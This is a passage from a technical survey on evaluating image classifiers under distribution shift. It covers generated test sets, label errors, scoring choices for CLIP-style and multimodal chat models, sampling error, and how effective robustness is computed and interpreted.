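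Other errors affect single images. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) generated ten pictures for each of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. Of these, 3.95% did not show the requested class, and porcupine was the only class with systematic errors. Photographs have wrong labels as well. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for 150 of 10,000 ImageNet images, no annotator agreed that the labelled object was present.

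Keeping only the images that models misclassify raises the share of wrong labels, as with ImageNet-A, and CLIP misclassified only 4 to 6% of the pool for ImageNet-D. If Stable Diffusion also generated the wrong object in 4% of the images (a rate taken from the 2022 test), most of CLIP's apparent mistakes could be correct classifications of mislabeled images. The validity of ImageNet-D therefore depends almost entirely on the manual check.

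That check was rather lenient, because the workers read the class name first and only had to agree with it, which is easier than naming the object themselves. The question about use makes sense for a ladle in a strange material, which may not look much like a ladle, but the workers did not have to say whether the models' answer would fit equally well. If 91% agreement means they confirmed 91% of the labels, about 9% remain in doubt, and even a perfect model might not score much above 91%.

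### Generated and edited tests since ImageNet-D

The prompts for ImageNet-D don't strictly change one factor at a time. A new background in the prompt can also produce a different backpack, in a different position. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, corrected this with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a network's weights. They trained each adapter to add one change, such as snow, to pictures of one class:

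θ* = θ + s × θ_LoRA

Here θ stands for Stable Diffusion's original weights and s for the strength of the change. At s = 0 the image has no added snow, and at s = 2.5, the highest strength tested, it has a lot. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the picture's layout forms, so the object mostly keeps its shape and place. The test set has 192,168 images covering 100 classes and 14 changes, eight of style and six of weather or air, at six strengths including zero.

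Changing a picture gradually can reveal a model's failure point, the lowest s at which it misclassifies the picture. Failures accumulate slowly with snow, while many of those with the cartoon style occur close to s = 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models may start to answer "comic book", which is also an ImageNet class. That answer is hardly a mistake for a cartoon-style picture, so the original label becomes doubtful even when the generator has worked as intended. The ranking of models can also change with the strength of the effect. An ordinary ViT beat the other designs on slightly painterly pictures but fell behind on strongly painterly ones.

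Textual inversion brings the generated pictures closer to ImageNet's by learning a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's photographs. Before any snow or cartoon style was added, a ResNet-50 classified 68% of ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures correctly and 74% of those made with the learned words. The Fréchet Inception Distance to ImageNet fell from 33.8 to 27.1. Learned words should also help with names like "papillon", because their meaning comes from the photographs.

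They also improved the automatic check of the labels. Earlier projects deleted pictures whose CLIP vectors were too far from that of the class name. On pictures that people had labelled, this method caught 90% of the wrong ones but threw away 36% of the right ones. Many of those were hard, so removing them made ResNet-50 seem more robust than it was. The new filter combines four measures. Two compare the picture with a description of the class, one that mentions the change and one that doesn't. The other two compare it with the unchanged picture, one using CLIP and one using DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The filter deletes a picture if at least two measures flag it. It caught 88% of the wrong pictures and threw away only 12% of the right ones. A later study with human participants found that about 1% of the pictures in the test set showed the wrong class.

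None of the networks in the filter were trained on ImageNet's labels, so it has no direct bias for or against standard models. But the filter keeps pictures that CLIP and DINOv2 can still match to the class, and CLIP and DINOv2 models are also among those tested. This bias is the opposite of ImageNet-D's. From no change to the strongest change, accuracy fell from 87% to 82% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 91% to 72% for ResNet-50. CLIP may be more robust to these changes, but the filter probably inflates its accuracy.

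Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the intended change does not cause every failure, because the generator has also learned to associate snow with other things. Their generated weather may also be too mild. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of photographs that includes real bad weather, and tested it on both generated and real weather images. Its accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% up to a strength of s = 1.5 and remained higher than on the real ones even at greater strengths. They attribute the gap to other differences in the photographs, such as poor image quality, but it would also appear if the generated fog were neater than real fog.

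This much control also requires more compute. Training the 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took another 350. Rendering an image for PUG takes about one second.

Editing the pictures is a simpler way to control for the background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) cuts objects out of their pictures and places them on plain black, plain white or random noise with a photograph-like mix of coarse and fine detail. If a model can't recognise a ladle on any of these, the strange kitchen in the original picture can't be the only cause of the error. Doing the same with ImageNet-D's 3,764 background images would show how many of the failures depend on the background.

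## Scoring different models on the same test set

Whoever scores a model on a finished test set still has to decide which answers the model may give, how to word the class names for a model that reads text, and how to resize the images. Some of these choices change the score by less than a point, and others by more than 50.

### Matching the classes

Test sets such as ImageNet-A and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so Taori and colleagues use class subsampling: they compare each model's score with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs from the same classes.

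Published tables often compare accuracies measured on different sets of classes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses matching classes in its plots, but its main table has a single ImageNet column, for all 1,000 classes. The table lists ResNet-50 at 76.1% on ImageNet and 35.1% on ImageNet-R, an apparent drop of 41 points. On ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R's 200 classes alone, ResNet-50 scores about 92%, so the drop is about 57 points.

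The evaluator also has to decide which answers to allow. A standard ImageNet model has 1,000 outputs, but ImageNet-R includes only 200 of those classes. For a cartoon of a lighthouse, the model's highest output may be "comic book", which is not an ImageNet-R class. The evaluator can count that as an error or take the highest output among the 200 ImageNet-R classes. For a CLIP-style model, the second option means writing sentences for only those 200 classes.

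Ignoring the outputs for classes that are not in the test set cannot lower a model's accuracy. If the right class has the highest of 1,000 outputs, it also has the highest of any 200 that include it. Random guessing improves too, from 0.1% to 0.5%. A model that chooses from 200 classes on photographs and from 1,000 on drawings will therefore seem to lose more accuracy than it does. Both test sets and every model have to be scored with the same list of classes.

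### Prompts that describe the test

As the gains from CLIP's templates showed, a zero-shot score depends on the sentences that describe the classes. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives the formula for combining templates. Write g(t, c) for the text encoder's vector for template t with class name c filled in, scaled to length one. The class vector w(c) is then

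m(c) = average of g(t, c) over all templates t

w(c) = m(c)/‖m(c)‖

The second step scales the average back to length one, so that no class gains an advantage from having a longer vector.

The conventional prompt is "a photo of a …", but most ImageNet-R images are not photos. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "This is an artistic rendering of …" for ImageNet-R and "This is a sketch of a …" for ImageNet-Sketch. *Rethinking Domain Adaptation and Generalization in the Era of CLIP* (2024) recommends adding such descriptions to raise accuracy.

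That advice is sensible for someone who knows that every picture will be a drawing. But ImageNet-R tests how robust a model is when the pictures are no longer photographs, and a prompt that specifies drawings reveals part of that shift to the model. A standard model has no input for such a hint, and a program that sorts mixed web images wouldn't know in advance which ones are cartoons.

The hint helps only if it affects some classes more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cartoon lighthouse has a similarity of 0.24 to "a photo of a lighthouse" and 0.25 to "a photo of a candle". If "artistic rendering" adds 0.05 to both, the model still answers "candle". If it adds 0.05 to the lighthouse and 0.03 to the candle, the model correctly answers "lighthouse". One could measure the hint's effect on a real test set by scoring the same model with both wordings.

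The usual set of 80 templates falls in between. OpenCLIP's *zero shot metadata* lists "a painting of the …" and "a … in a video game" among them, and its shorter set of seven includes "a origami …" and "art of the …". These templates mention several of ImageNet-R's styles without specifying which style the test contains, and an evaluator can use them unchanged for ImageNet's photographs. They are therefore fairer than a prompt written for one test set.

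Prompts can also fit ImageNet too closely. Wang, Jia and colleagues replaced CLIP's hand-written prompts with learned ones, using a search that swaps words in and out to reduce the classification error. The results for ViT-B/16, in percent, were:

| Prompts | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 66.94 | 62.52 | 77.82 | 53.45 | 48.47 |
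| Learned | 69.51 | 63.11 | 76.83 | 53.08 | 48.43 |
| Change (points) | +2.57 | +0.59 | −0.99 | −0.37 | −0.04 |

Wang, Jia and colleagues found that all six CLIP models in their study gained accuracy on ImageNet and lost a little on ImageNet-R. They conclude that prompts have little effect on robustness. That is a fair description of accuracy on the shifted test sets, but the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy grew from 4.4 to 6.4 points even though the image encoder had not changed.

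### Multimodal chat models

A multimodal chat model such as GPT-4o replies in text and has no fixed list of outputs, so the evaluator has to convert its reply into a class. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this.

- **Free text.** The model names the main object in its own words. A text encoder turns the reply into a vector, and the nearest class name becomes the prediction.
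- **Closed list.** The prompt contains all 1,000 class names and the model must pick one. Any other reply counts as wrong, unless the evaluator maps it to the nearest class name as with free text.
- **Multiple choice.** The model picks from four class names, one of them correct. The wrong options are either random or classes that EVA-02, a strong ImageNet classifier, tends to confuse with the right one.

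The table gives accuracy in percent, measured against ImageNet's original labels. The first three columns cover 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, and the last two cover one image from each of those classes.

| Model | Free text | Closed list | Closed list with mapping | Four options, random | Four options, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 99.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 99.3 | 85.8 |
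| InternVL3.5 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 99.6 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 99.3 | 79.9 |

The four models score almost the same when the wrong options are random, but they differ by up to 32 points on the closed list. LLaVA-OneVision is slightly ahead of InternVL3.5 with free text but falls far behind it on the closed list. Much of that drop comes from not following instructions, since 27% of LLaVA-OneVision's replies were not on the list, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

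Correcting for guessing does not remove the gap between the columns. GPT-4o's 90.7% with hard options is what it would score by recognising about 88% of the images and guessing on the rest, and 88% is still far above its closed-list score. The options also help by removing almost all the classes that the model might have confused with the right one. ImageNet-D's two-option test has the same problem.

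The free-text scores depend on the text encoder. GPT-4o scores 64.1% using Sentence-BERT without templates, and 70.9% using the text encoder of SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style model, with templates. Kisel and colleagues chose the encoder that gave each model the highest accuracy on these same images, so the scores in the free-text column are probably slightly inflated.

Smaller details also had large effects:

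- **Names or numbers.** When the models had to reply with a class number instead of a name, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 70.2% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 42.6% to 7.7%.
- **Pictures per request.** LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% with one picture at a time and 27.2% with ten. Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o hardly changed.
- **Order.** When all ten pictures in a request came from the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to repeat one answer for the whole group.

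The last effect is easy to produce by accident. Image datasets often keep each class in its own folder, so a script that reads the files in order will send pictures of one class together. Shuffling the files first removes most of the problem, and sending one picture per request removes all of it.

Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o because technical problems kept them from testing GPT-5 reliably, so these accuracies are a poor guide to current models. The finding that accuracy differs between scoring methods should last longer, though the sizes of the differences will change too.

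### Errors in ImageNet's own labels

Kisel and colleagues also asked trained annotators to relabel each of those 31,250 images with every ImageNet class it shows. The original label was not among the new ones in 9.6% of the images, and another 4.3% showed no ImageNet class. ImageNet's organisers had found a much lower error rate, with five errors in 1,500 images. The annotators refined the class definitions as they worked, which may explain part of the difference. The relabelling mostly left out wild animals, which are hard to label without expert knowledge.

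Under the new scoring, an answer is right if it matches any of an image's labels. Both scorings treat near-identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", as the same.

| Model | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (chat model) | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 |
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (CLIP-style) | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 |
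| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet's labels) | 88.2 | 88.9 | +0.7 |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet's labels) | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 |

The new scoring is more lenient, because many images now have several right answers and every model gets credit for the images without a valid label. EVA-02 still gained nothing. It had trained on ImageNet's labels and probably learned some of their mistakes, which count as correct under the original validation labels. On the 1,894 images with a single new label that contradicts the old one, EVA-02 scored 26.8% and GPT-4o 38.3%.

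On the scatter plot, correcting the original test set's labels would move CLIP-style models about three or four points to the right and leave classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels nearly where they are. If the shifted test set's labels stayed the same, the CLIP-style models would be less far above the line for the other classifiers.

The new labels have errors too. In a second round, annotators reviewed images whose old and new labels differed and saw anonymous suggestions, including GPT-4o's answer. They accepted that answer in about half the cases, alone or alongside another label. Seeing it may have influenced them, but the first round's software also showed 20 model predictions with each image, which may have influenced them too.

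### Sampling error

Because a test set is only a sample, chance affects every score. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 65% on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, this gives 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/10,000) = 0.0093, or about ±0.9 points. The margin at the same accuracy for other test sets is:

| Test set | Images | 95% margin at 65% accuracy (points) |
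|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | ±0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | ±0.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | ±0.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | ±1.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 1,109 | ±2.8 |

Claimed gains are often about this size. The most robust of the high-accuracy models that Taori and colleagues tested were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the standard models' line. Their plots use 99.5% intervals, which are about 1.4 times as wide as 95% intervals. With 204 models, about ten of the 95% intervals should miss the true value, compared with about one of the 99.5% intervals.

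Testing two models on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. For example, learned prompts gained 0.59 points on ImageNetV2, or 59 images. If, hypothetically, the new prompts corrected 450 answers and spoiled 391, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(450 + 391) = 57 images, so the gain would be only just larger than chance would explain. With twice as many changed answers, the margin would be 80 images and the gain could easily be due to chance. Publishing each model's answer for every image makes this check possible.

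Repeating a test on the same images doesn't reduce sampling error. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times on the same 625 images at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, and report 74.69% ± 0.19. That interval covers only the variation between runs. On a different sample of 625 images, the accuracy could differ by about 3.4 points either way.

### Preprocessing and model versions

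Most classifiers accept pictures of one fixed size. A common recipe shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224 square. For a photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, that discards about 43% of the area. Shrinking the shorter side directly to 224 pixels would discard only 25%, so it may keep an object near the edge that the first recipe cuts off. Borji found large gains in accuracy from cropping ObjectNet pictures, which shows how much framing can matter.

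Input size also varies between models. The version of EVA-02 that Kisel and colleagues tested takes images 448 pixels wide, which have four times as many pixels as 224-pixel ones. Its lead over a model with smaller inputs may come partly from the extra detail, especially when the objects are small. If the test images are only 224 pixels wide, enlarging them for EVA-02 adds no detail.

The same architecture name can refer to different models. ResNet-101's ImageNet accuracy is 67.7% in *ImageNet-D*, 76.2% in the table by Wang, Jia and colleagues, and 82.3% in *PUG*. Differences that large probably come from different trained weights, with preprocessing adding to them. Before testing a model on shifted images, it is worth checking that its accuracy on ImageNet's validation set is within a few tenths of a point of its developers' figure.

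### Checklist for reading a results table

- Does the ImageNet column cover the same classes as the shifted column, and did every model choose from the same list of answers?
- Which sentences did the CLIP-style models get, and do they describe the style of the test images?
- Did the chat models answer freely, from the full list or from a few options, and who chose the wrong options?
- Did each request contain one picture or several, and in what order?
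- Do the scores use ImageNet's original labels or corrected ones?
- Which trained weights and input size did the authors use?
- Is the difference between two models larger than the margin for that number of images?

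## Computing effective robustness

A measure of robustness has to combine each model's scores on the two test sets. Taori and colleagues start from a hypothetical pair of models. The first falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is the better choice for anyone who only needs to classify the shifted images. But its lead shrinks from ten points to one, so Taori and colleagues call the first model more robust.

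Neither accuracy under shift nor the size of the accuracy drop isolates robustness, because both also depend on a model's general accuracy. The standard models AlexNet and PNASNet, for example, lie on nearly the same line but lost different amounts of accuracy on ImageNetV2. To interpret a drop of 5 or 14 points, one has to know how much standard models of the same accuracy lose.

### The baseline

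The baseline β(x) is the OOD accuracy to expect from a standard model with ID accuracy x. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

Here logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), and expit(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) reverses it. The slope w and the intercept b come from a line fitted to the standard models. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's actual and predicted accuracy:

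ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

The ratio x/(1 − x) is the model's odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. If w = 1 and b = −0.6 (invented values), the shift multiplies every standard model's odds by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. Another model might have 76% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy.

1. Its odds on the ID test are 0.76/0.24 = 3.17, and the logarithm of that is 1.153.
2. Multiplying by w and adding b gives 1.153 − 0.6 = 0.553.
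3. Converting back gives expit(0.553) = 0.635, so the baseline predicts 63.5%.
4. The model scored 70%, so ρ = 70 − 63.5 = +6.5 points.

For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the same line predicts 83.2%. To reach a ρ of +6.5, this model would need 89.7% under shift, only 0.3 points below its ID accuracy. A model with no accuracy drop would have a ρ of +12.5 at 76% ID accuracy but only +6.8 at 90%.

With these parameters, the first model in the opening pair has a ρ of +6.3 and the second has −7.2. The exact values depend on the invented line, but the first model has the higher ρ for any baseline that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90%.

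The invented line is close to the one Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted for ImageNetV2 in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, with w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896. For ResNet-152, which scores 78.3% on ImageNet, their line predicts 66.7% on ImageNetV2. The model scored 67.0%, so its ρ is +0.3.

### Relative robustness

A method can raise ρ and still make a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had a robustness intervention with the same model f without it:

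τ = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f

The next table uses the line from the worked example, and all its accuracies are invented.

| Version of the model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | ρ (points) | τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 0 | – |
| Trained for longer | 80 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0 | +5.2 |
| With method A | 65 | 58 | 50.5 | +7.5 | −5.5 |
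| With method B | 77 | 70 | 64.8 | +5.2 | +6.5 |

Longer training improves accuracy on the shifted images, but only as much as the model's higher ID accuracy predicts. Method A has the highest ρ in the table, but it lowers accuracy on both test sets, so it isn't worth using. Only method B improves accuracy on the shifted images by more than its gain in ID accuracy predicts. A useful robustness intervention therefore needs both a positive ρ and a positive τ.

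Adversarial training is a real counterpart to Method A. It teaches a model to resist tiny pixel changes computed to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, where the OOD score counts a model's worst answer among neighbouring video frames. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged a ρ of +4.3 points but a τ of −8.5 points. They were steadier from frame to frame than expected from their accuracy, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the worst frames.

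Calculating τ requires a version of the model without the intervention. CLIP has no obvious counterpart, because its training data, training objective and architecture all differ from those of a standard model. Claims about its robustness are therefore based mostly on ρ.

### Choosing the baseline models

To fit the line, one converts each baseline model's accuracies to u = logit(ID accuracy) and v = logit(OOD accuracy) and applies ordinary least squares. With ū and v̄ for the averages over the models, this gives

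w = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄)/Σ(u − ū)²

b = v̄ − w × ū

Taori and colleagues fit the line using only standard models. Including robust models would raise the line and understate those models' effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues chose differently because they wanted to compare models trained on different datasets. In one experiment they fitted a single line to 148 models, some trained on CIFAR-10, some on ImageNet and some on both, with CIFAR-10 as the ID test set. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer set of test images, the CIFAR-10 models had an average ρ of −1.65 points and the ImageNet models had an average of +3.91. The CIFAR-10 models would have averaged about zero on a line fitted only to them, so the negative value doesn't mean they were unusually fragile. A ρ of zero means that a model is typical of the baseline models, so a published ρ is hard to interpret without a list of those models.

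The baseline models should also cover a wide range of accuracies. Andreassen and colleagues added simple, low-accuracy classifiers to their CIFAR-10 baseline for this reason. Shi and colleagues trained networks on fractions of the data to get weaker models, and discarded those with less than 5% ImageNet accuracy.

If all the models have nearly the same ID accuracy, the denominator in the formula for w is close to zero, and small errors in the scores can change the slope greatly. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports this problem for models that classify blood cells. Their ID accuracies all lay between 98% and 99.7%, so ranking them by ρ gave the same order as ranking them by their scores on the shifted images. The paper recommends comparing the rankings directly.

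### Logit, probit or plain accuracy

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies must fail somewhere. The logit scale has no such limits, and it gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors and adds 0.75 to the logit, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20.

The probit scale is a close alternative to the logit scale. It replaces an accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution falls, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) uses it for most of its plots. Andreassen and colleagues compared all three scales on ImageNetV2 and got an R² (the share of the variation that the line explains) of 0.984 for plain accuracy, 0.995 for probit and 0.996 for logit. These results clearly support transforming the accuracies but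 give little reason to prefer either transformation.

The choice matters more outside the range of the baseline models. One can see this by drawing a line through just two models, AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet, 44.0% on ImageNetV2) and PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%), and reading off its predictions.

| Scale | Predicted OOD accuracy at 70% ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy at 95% ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
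| Plain accuracy | 58.4% | 85.1% |
| Probit | 57.5% | 89.3% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 90.0% |

The plain-scale and logit-scale predictions differ by about one point at an ImageNet accuracy of 70%, which lies between the accuracies of the two models, and by five points at 95%. A new model with 95% on ImageNet and 88% on ImageNetV2 would have a ρ of +2.9 on the plain scale and −2.0 on the logit scale.

Even on the logit scale, the line may not stay straight beyond the most accurate baseline model. In the list published by Taori and colleagues, EfficientNet-L2 has a ρ of +1.1 on ImageNetV2 at 88.3% ImageNet accuracy. No model in the list trained only on ImageNet exceeds 85.4%, so this ρ depends on extrapolating the line by about three points or more.

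### One line or several

Some test sets need more than one line. ImageNet-A has a bend at ResNet-50's accuracy, so Taori and colleagues fitted it in two pieces. With a single line, models would get a positive or negative ρ just because of which side of the bend they were on. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their study.

On photographs from wildlife cameras, with new camera locations as the shift, Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. The choice of baseline depends on the question. To test whether pretraining adds robustness, researchers can compare pretrained models with the from-scratch line. The pretrained line is a fairer baseline for new ways of adapting pretrained models, because comparing them with the from-scratch line would attribute the effect of pretraining to the new method.

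The freedom to choose which models the line is fitted to can be abused, because any group of models will have an average ρ near zero relative to a line fitted to that group. Choosing the groups before looking at the plot is safer. For models trained on two different datasets, Shi and colleagues replace the line with a plane that predicts OOD accuracy from accuracy on two ID test sets.

### How uncertain ρ is

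Taori and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their lines with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 random samples of the baseline models, allowing repeats within each sample, and fitted a line to each sample. At a given ID accuracy, the middle 95% of these lines' predictions is the interval for the original line. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because many of the baseline models are variants of the same few architectures and so aren't fully independent.

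The interval also leaves out how far individual models scatter around the line. Among the standard models in the published list for ImageNetV2, a wide ResNet-101 lies 0.87 points below the line and an SE-ResNeXt-101 lies 0.47 points above it. Two ordinary ResNet-50s, each with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, have ρ values of −0.77 and −0.36. A ρ of +0.5 on ImageNetV2 is therefore very weak evidence that a new method improves effective robustness.

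This scatter is better for judging ρ than the ±0.9-point margin of error from testing on only 10,000 images. If the sampled images happen to be hard, every model scores lower and the line moves down too, so much of that error cancels out of ρ.

For some shifts, no line predicts OOD accuracy well from ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images on images from a new hospital. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, to 95%. If a fitted line predicted 75% for these models (an invented figure), their ρ would range from about −25 to +20 without any robustness intervention. The variation remained large even after averaging each model over ten training runs.

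### One shifted test set or an average

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) fits one line to the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Its slope is 0.76 and its intercept is −1.49. The next table applies that line to three of the paper's ResNet-50 models. The paper reports accuracies in whole percentages, so each ρ could be off by about a point.

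| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on the five sets (%) | Predicted average (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 70 | 30 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 60 | 44 | 23.5 | +20.5 |
| CLIP, further trained on ImageNet | 76 | 43 | 35.1 | +7.9 |

An average is simple, but it hides large differences between the sets. Taori and colleagues found values of ρ up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, while the best high-accuracy models reached about 2 points on ImageNetV2. A model with a ρ of +30 on ImageNet-R and zero on four other sets would average +6, which doesn't reflect its robustness on any of the five. The average also includes ImageNet-A, so a single straight line has to fit that set's bend. Fitting a separate line for each set and publishing every ρ avoids both problems, and readers can still average the values.

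The five sets cover different classes, so no single ImageNet accuracy covers the same classes as all of them. This matters less for ρ than for the plain accuracy drop, because the mismatch also affects the baseline models, and the line fitted to them accounts for most of it. Taori and colleagues redrew their plots with accuracy on all 1,000 classes and reported that their conclusions held.

### Comparing ρ between models

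Comparing values of ρ can be misleading, as the two CLIP models in the table show. Further training on ImageNet lowered ρ by 12.6 points, although average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell by only one point. The other 11.6 points come from the higher ImageNet accuracy, which raised the predicted average from 23.5% to 35.1%. The model did become less robust in the sense that ρ measures, since it gained 16 points on ImageNet and none on the five-set average. Accuracy may still have fallen by more than one point on some sets and risen on others.

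ρ can even fall while a model improves on both tests. Andreassen and colleagues observed this late in the further training of pretrained networks. Choosing the training step with the highest ρ would have meant choosing a less accurate model.

Differences in ID accuracy also make ρ hard to compare near the ceiling. On the line from the worked example, a ρ of +6.5 points at 76% ID accuracy corresponds to 0.29 on the logit scale, but the same 0.29 at 90% corresponds to only 3.7 points. Whether the two models are equally robust depends on whether robustness is measured in points or odds, and the definition of ρ doesn't settle that. Comparing models with similar ID accuracy avoids the problem.

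Some papers instead use the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, which needs no baseline but tends to rise with accuracy. For models exactly on the example line, the ratio is 84% at 76% ID accuracy and 92% at 90%, although all of them have a ρ of zero. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, calls this ratio "effective robustness" and warns that it differs from the usual definition. Across 15 training runs of small vision transformers, the ratio had a correlation of +0.98 with the length of training. When Ponnock instead measured distances from a line fitted to baseline models, the correlations were negative for all three baseline groups, between −0.56 and −0.85. The longer runs had gained accuracy under shift, but less than their ID accuracy predicted. The baseline models covered only 82.5% to 89.3% ID accuracy, which is too narrow a range for a firm estimate.

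A very poor model can also have a high ρ. The ImageNetV2 list published by Taori and colleagues includes a ResNet-50 trained on images with defocus blur. Its ρ is +1.3, slightly above EfficientNet-L2's +1.1, but its accuracy is 31.9% on ImageNet and about 25% on ImageNetV2, where an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 63%. The least accurate standard model in the list is AlexNet, at 56.5% on ImageNet, so the baseline used to compute the +1.3 is an extrapolation. Reporting both accuracies next to ρ makes such cases easy to spot.

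## How closely accuracy under shift follows ImageNet accuracy

Effective robustness measures a model's distance from a line, so it is only useful where standard models lie close to that line. They do on several natural shifts, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". On other shifts the models scatter widely, and on a few, models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse under the shift.

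### The fits for ImageNet models

For each test set, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracies of their standard models on the logit scale. The table gives the r² of each fit. The last two test sets consist of video frames labelled with broader classes than ImageNet's.

| Test set | Classes compared | r² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 30 | 0.95 |
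| YTBB-Robust | 24 | 0.83 |

Taori and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker fit on YTBB-Robust. Its classes don't match ImageNet's well, and it has only 2,530 images. Size is probably not the main reason, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust is even smaller, with 1,109 images, and has a better fit.

Models with the same ImageNet accuracy can still differ noticeably in OOD accuracy when r² is 0.95. A model's typical distance from the line is roughly √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the OOD accuracies. If that standard deviation is 8 points (an invented figure), the typical distance is 0.5 points for an r² of 0.996, 1.8 points for 0.95 and 3.3 points for 0.83. A ρ of +2 would then stand out on ImageNetV2 but not on ObjectNet. A wider range of model accuracies also raises r², even if the models scatter just as much around the line.

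### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models to see how far the pattern extends. Besides neural networks, they included older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image using the labels of the most similar training images. They fitted the lines on the probit scale.

| Training data | Shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
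| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (shrunken ImageNet pictures) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (another image collection) | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
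| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Most of these fits are excellent. The last one is not, although Miller and colleagues list it among the precise trends.

They then trained models on CIFAR-10 in different ways and tested them on CIFAR-10.2. They changed the models' size, regularisation and optimiser, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of it. R² was 0.99 in each case. A network trained on less data is less accurate on both test sets, but by about as much as the line predicts. The same held for CINIC-10, fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images. Training on different data sometimes moves a model off the line.

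Older theory gave little reason to expect this. Its guarantees have the form

|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ d(D, D′)

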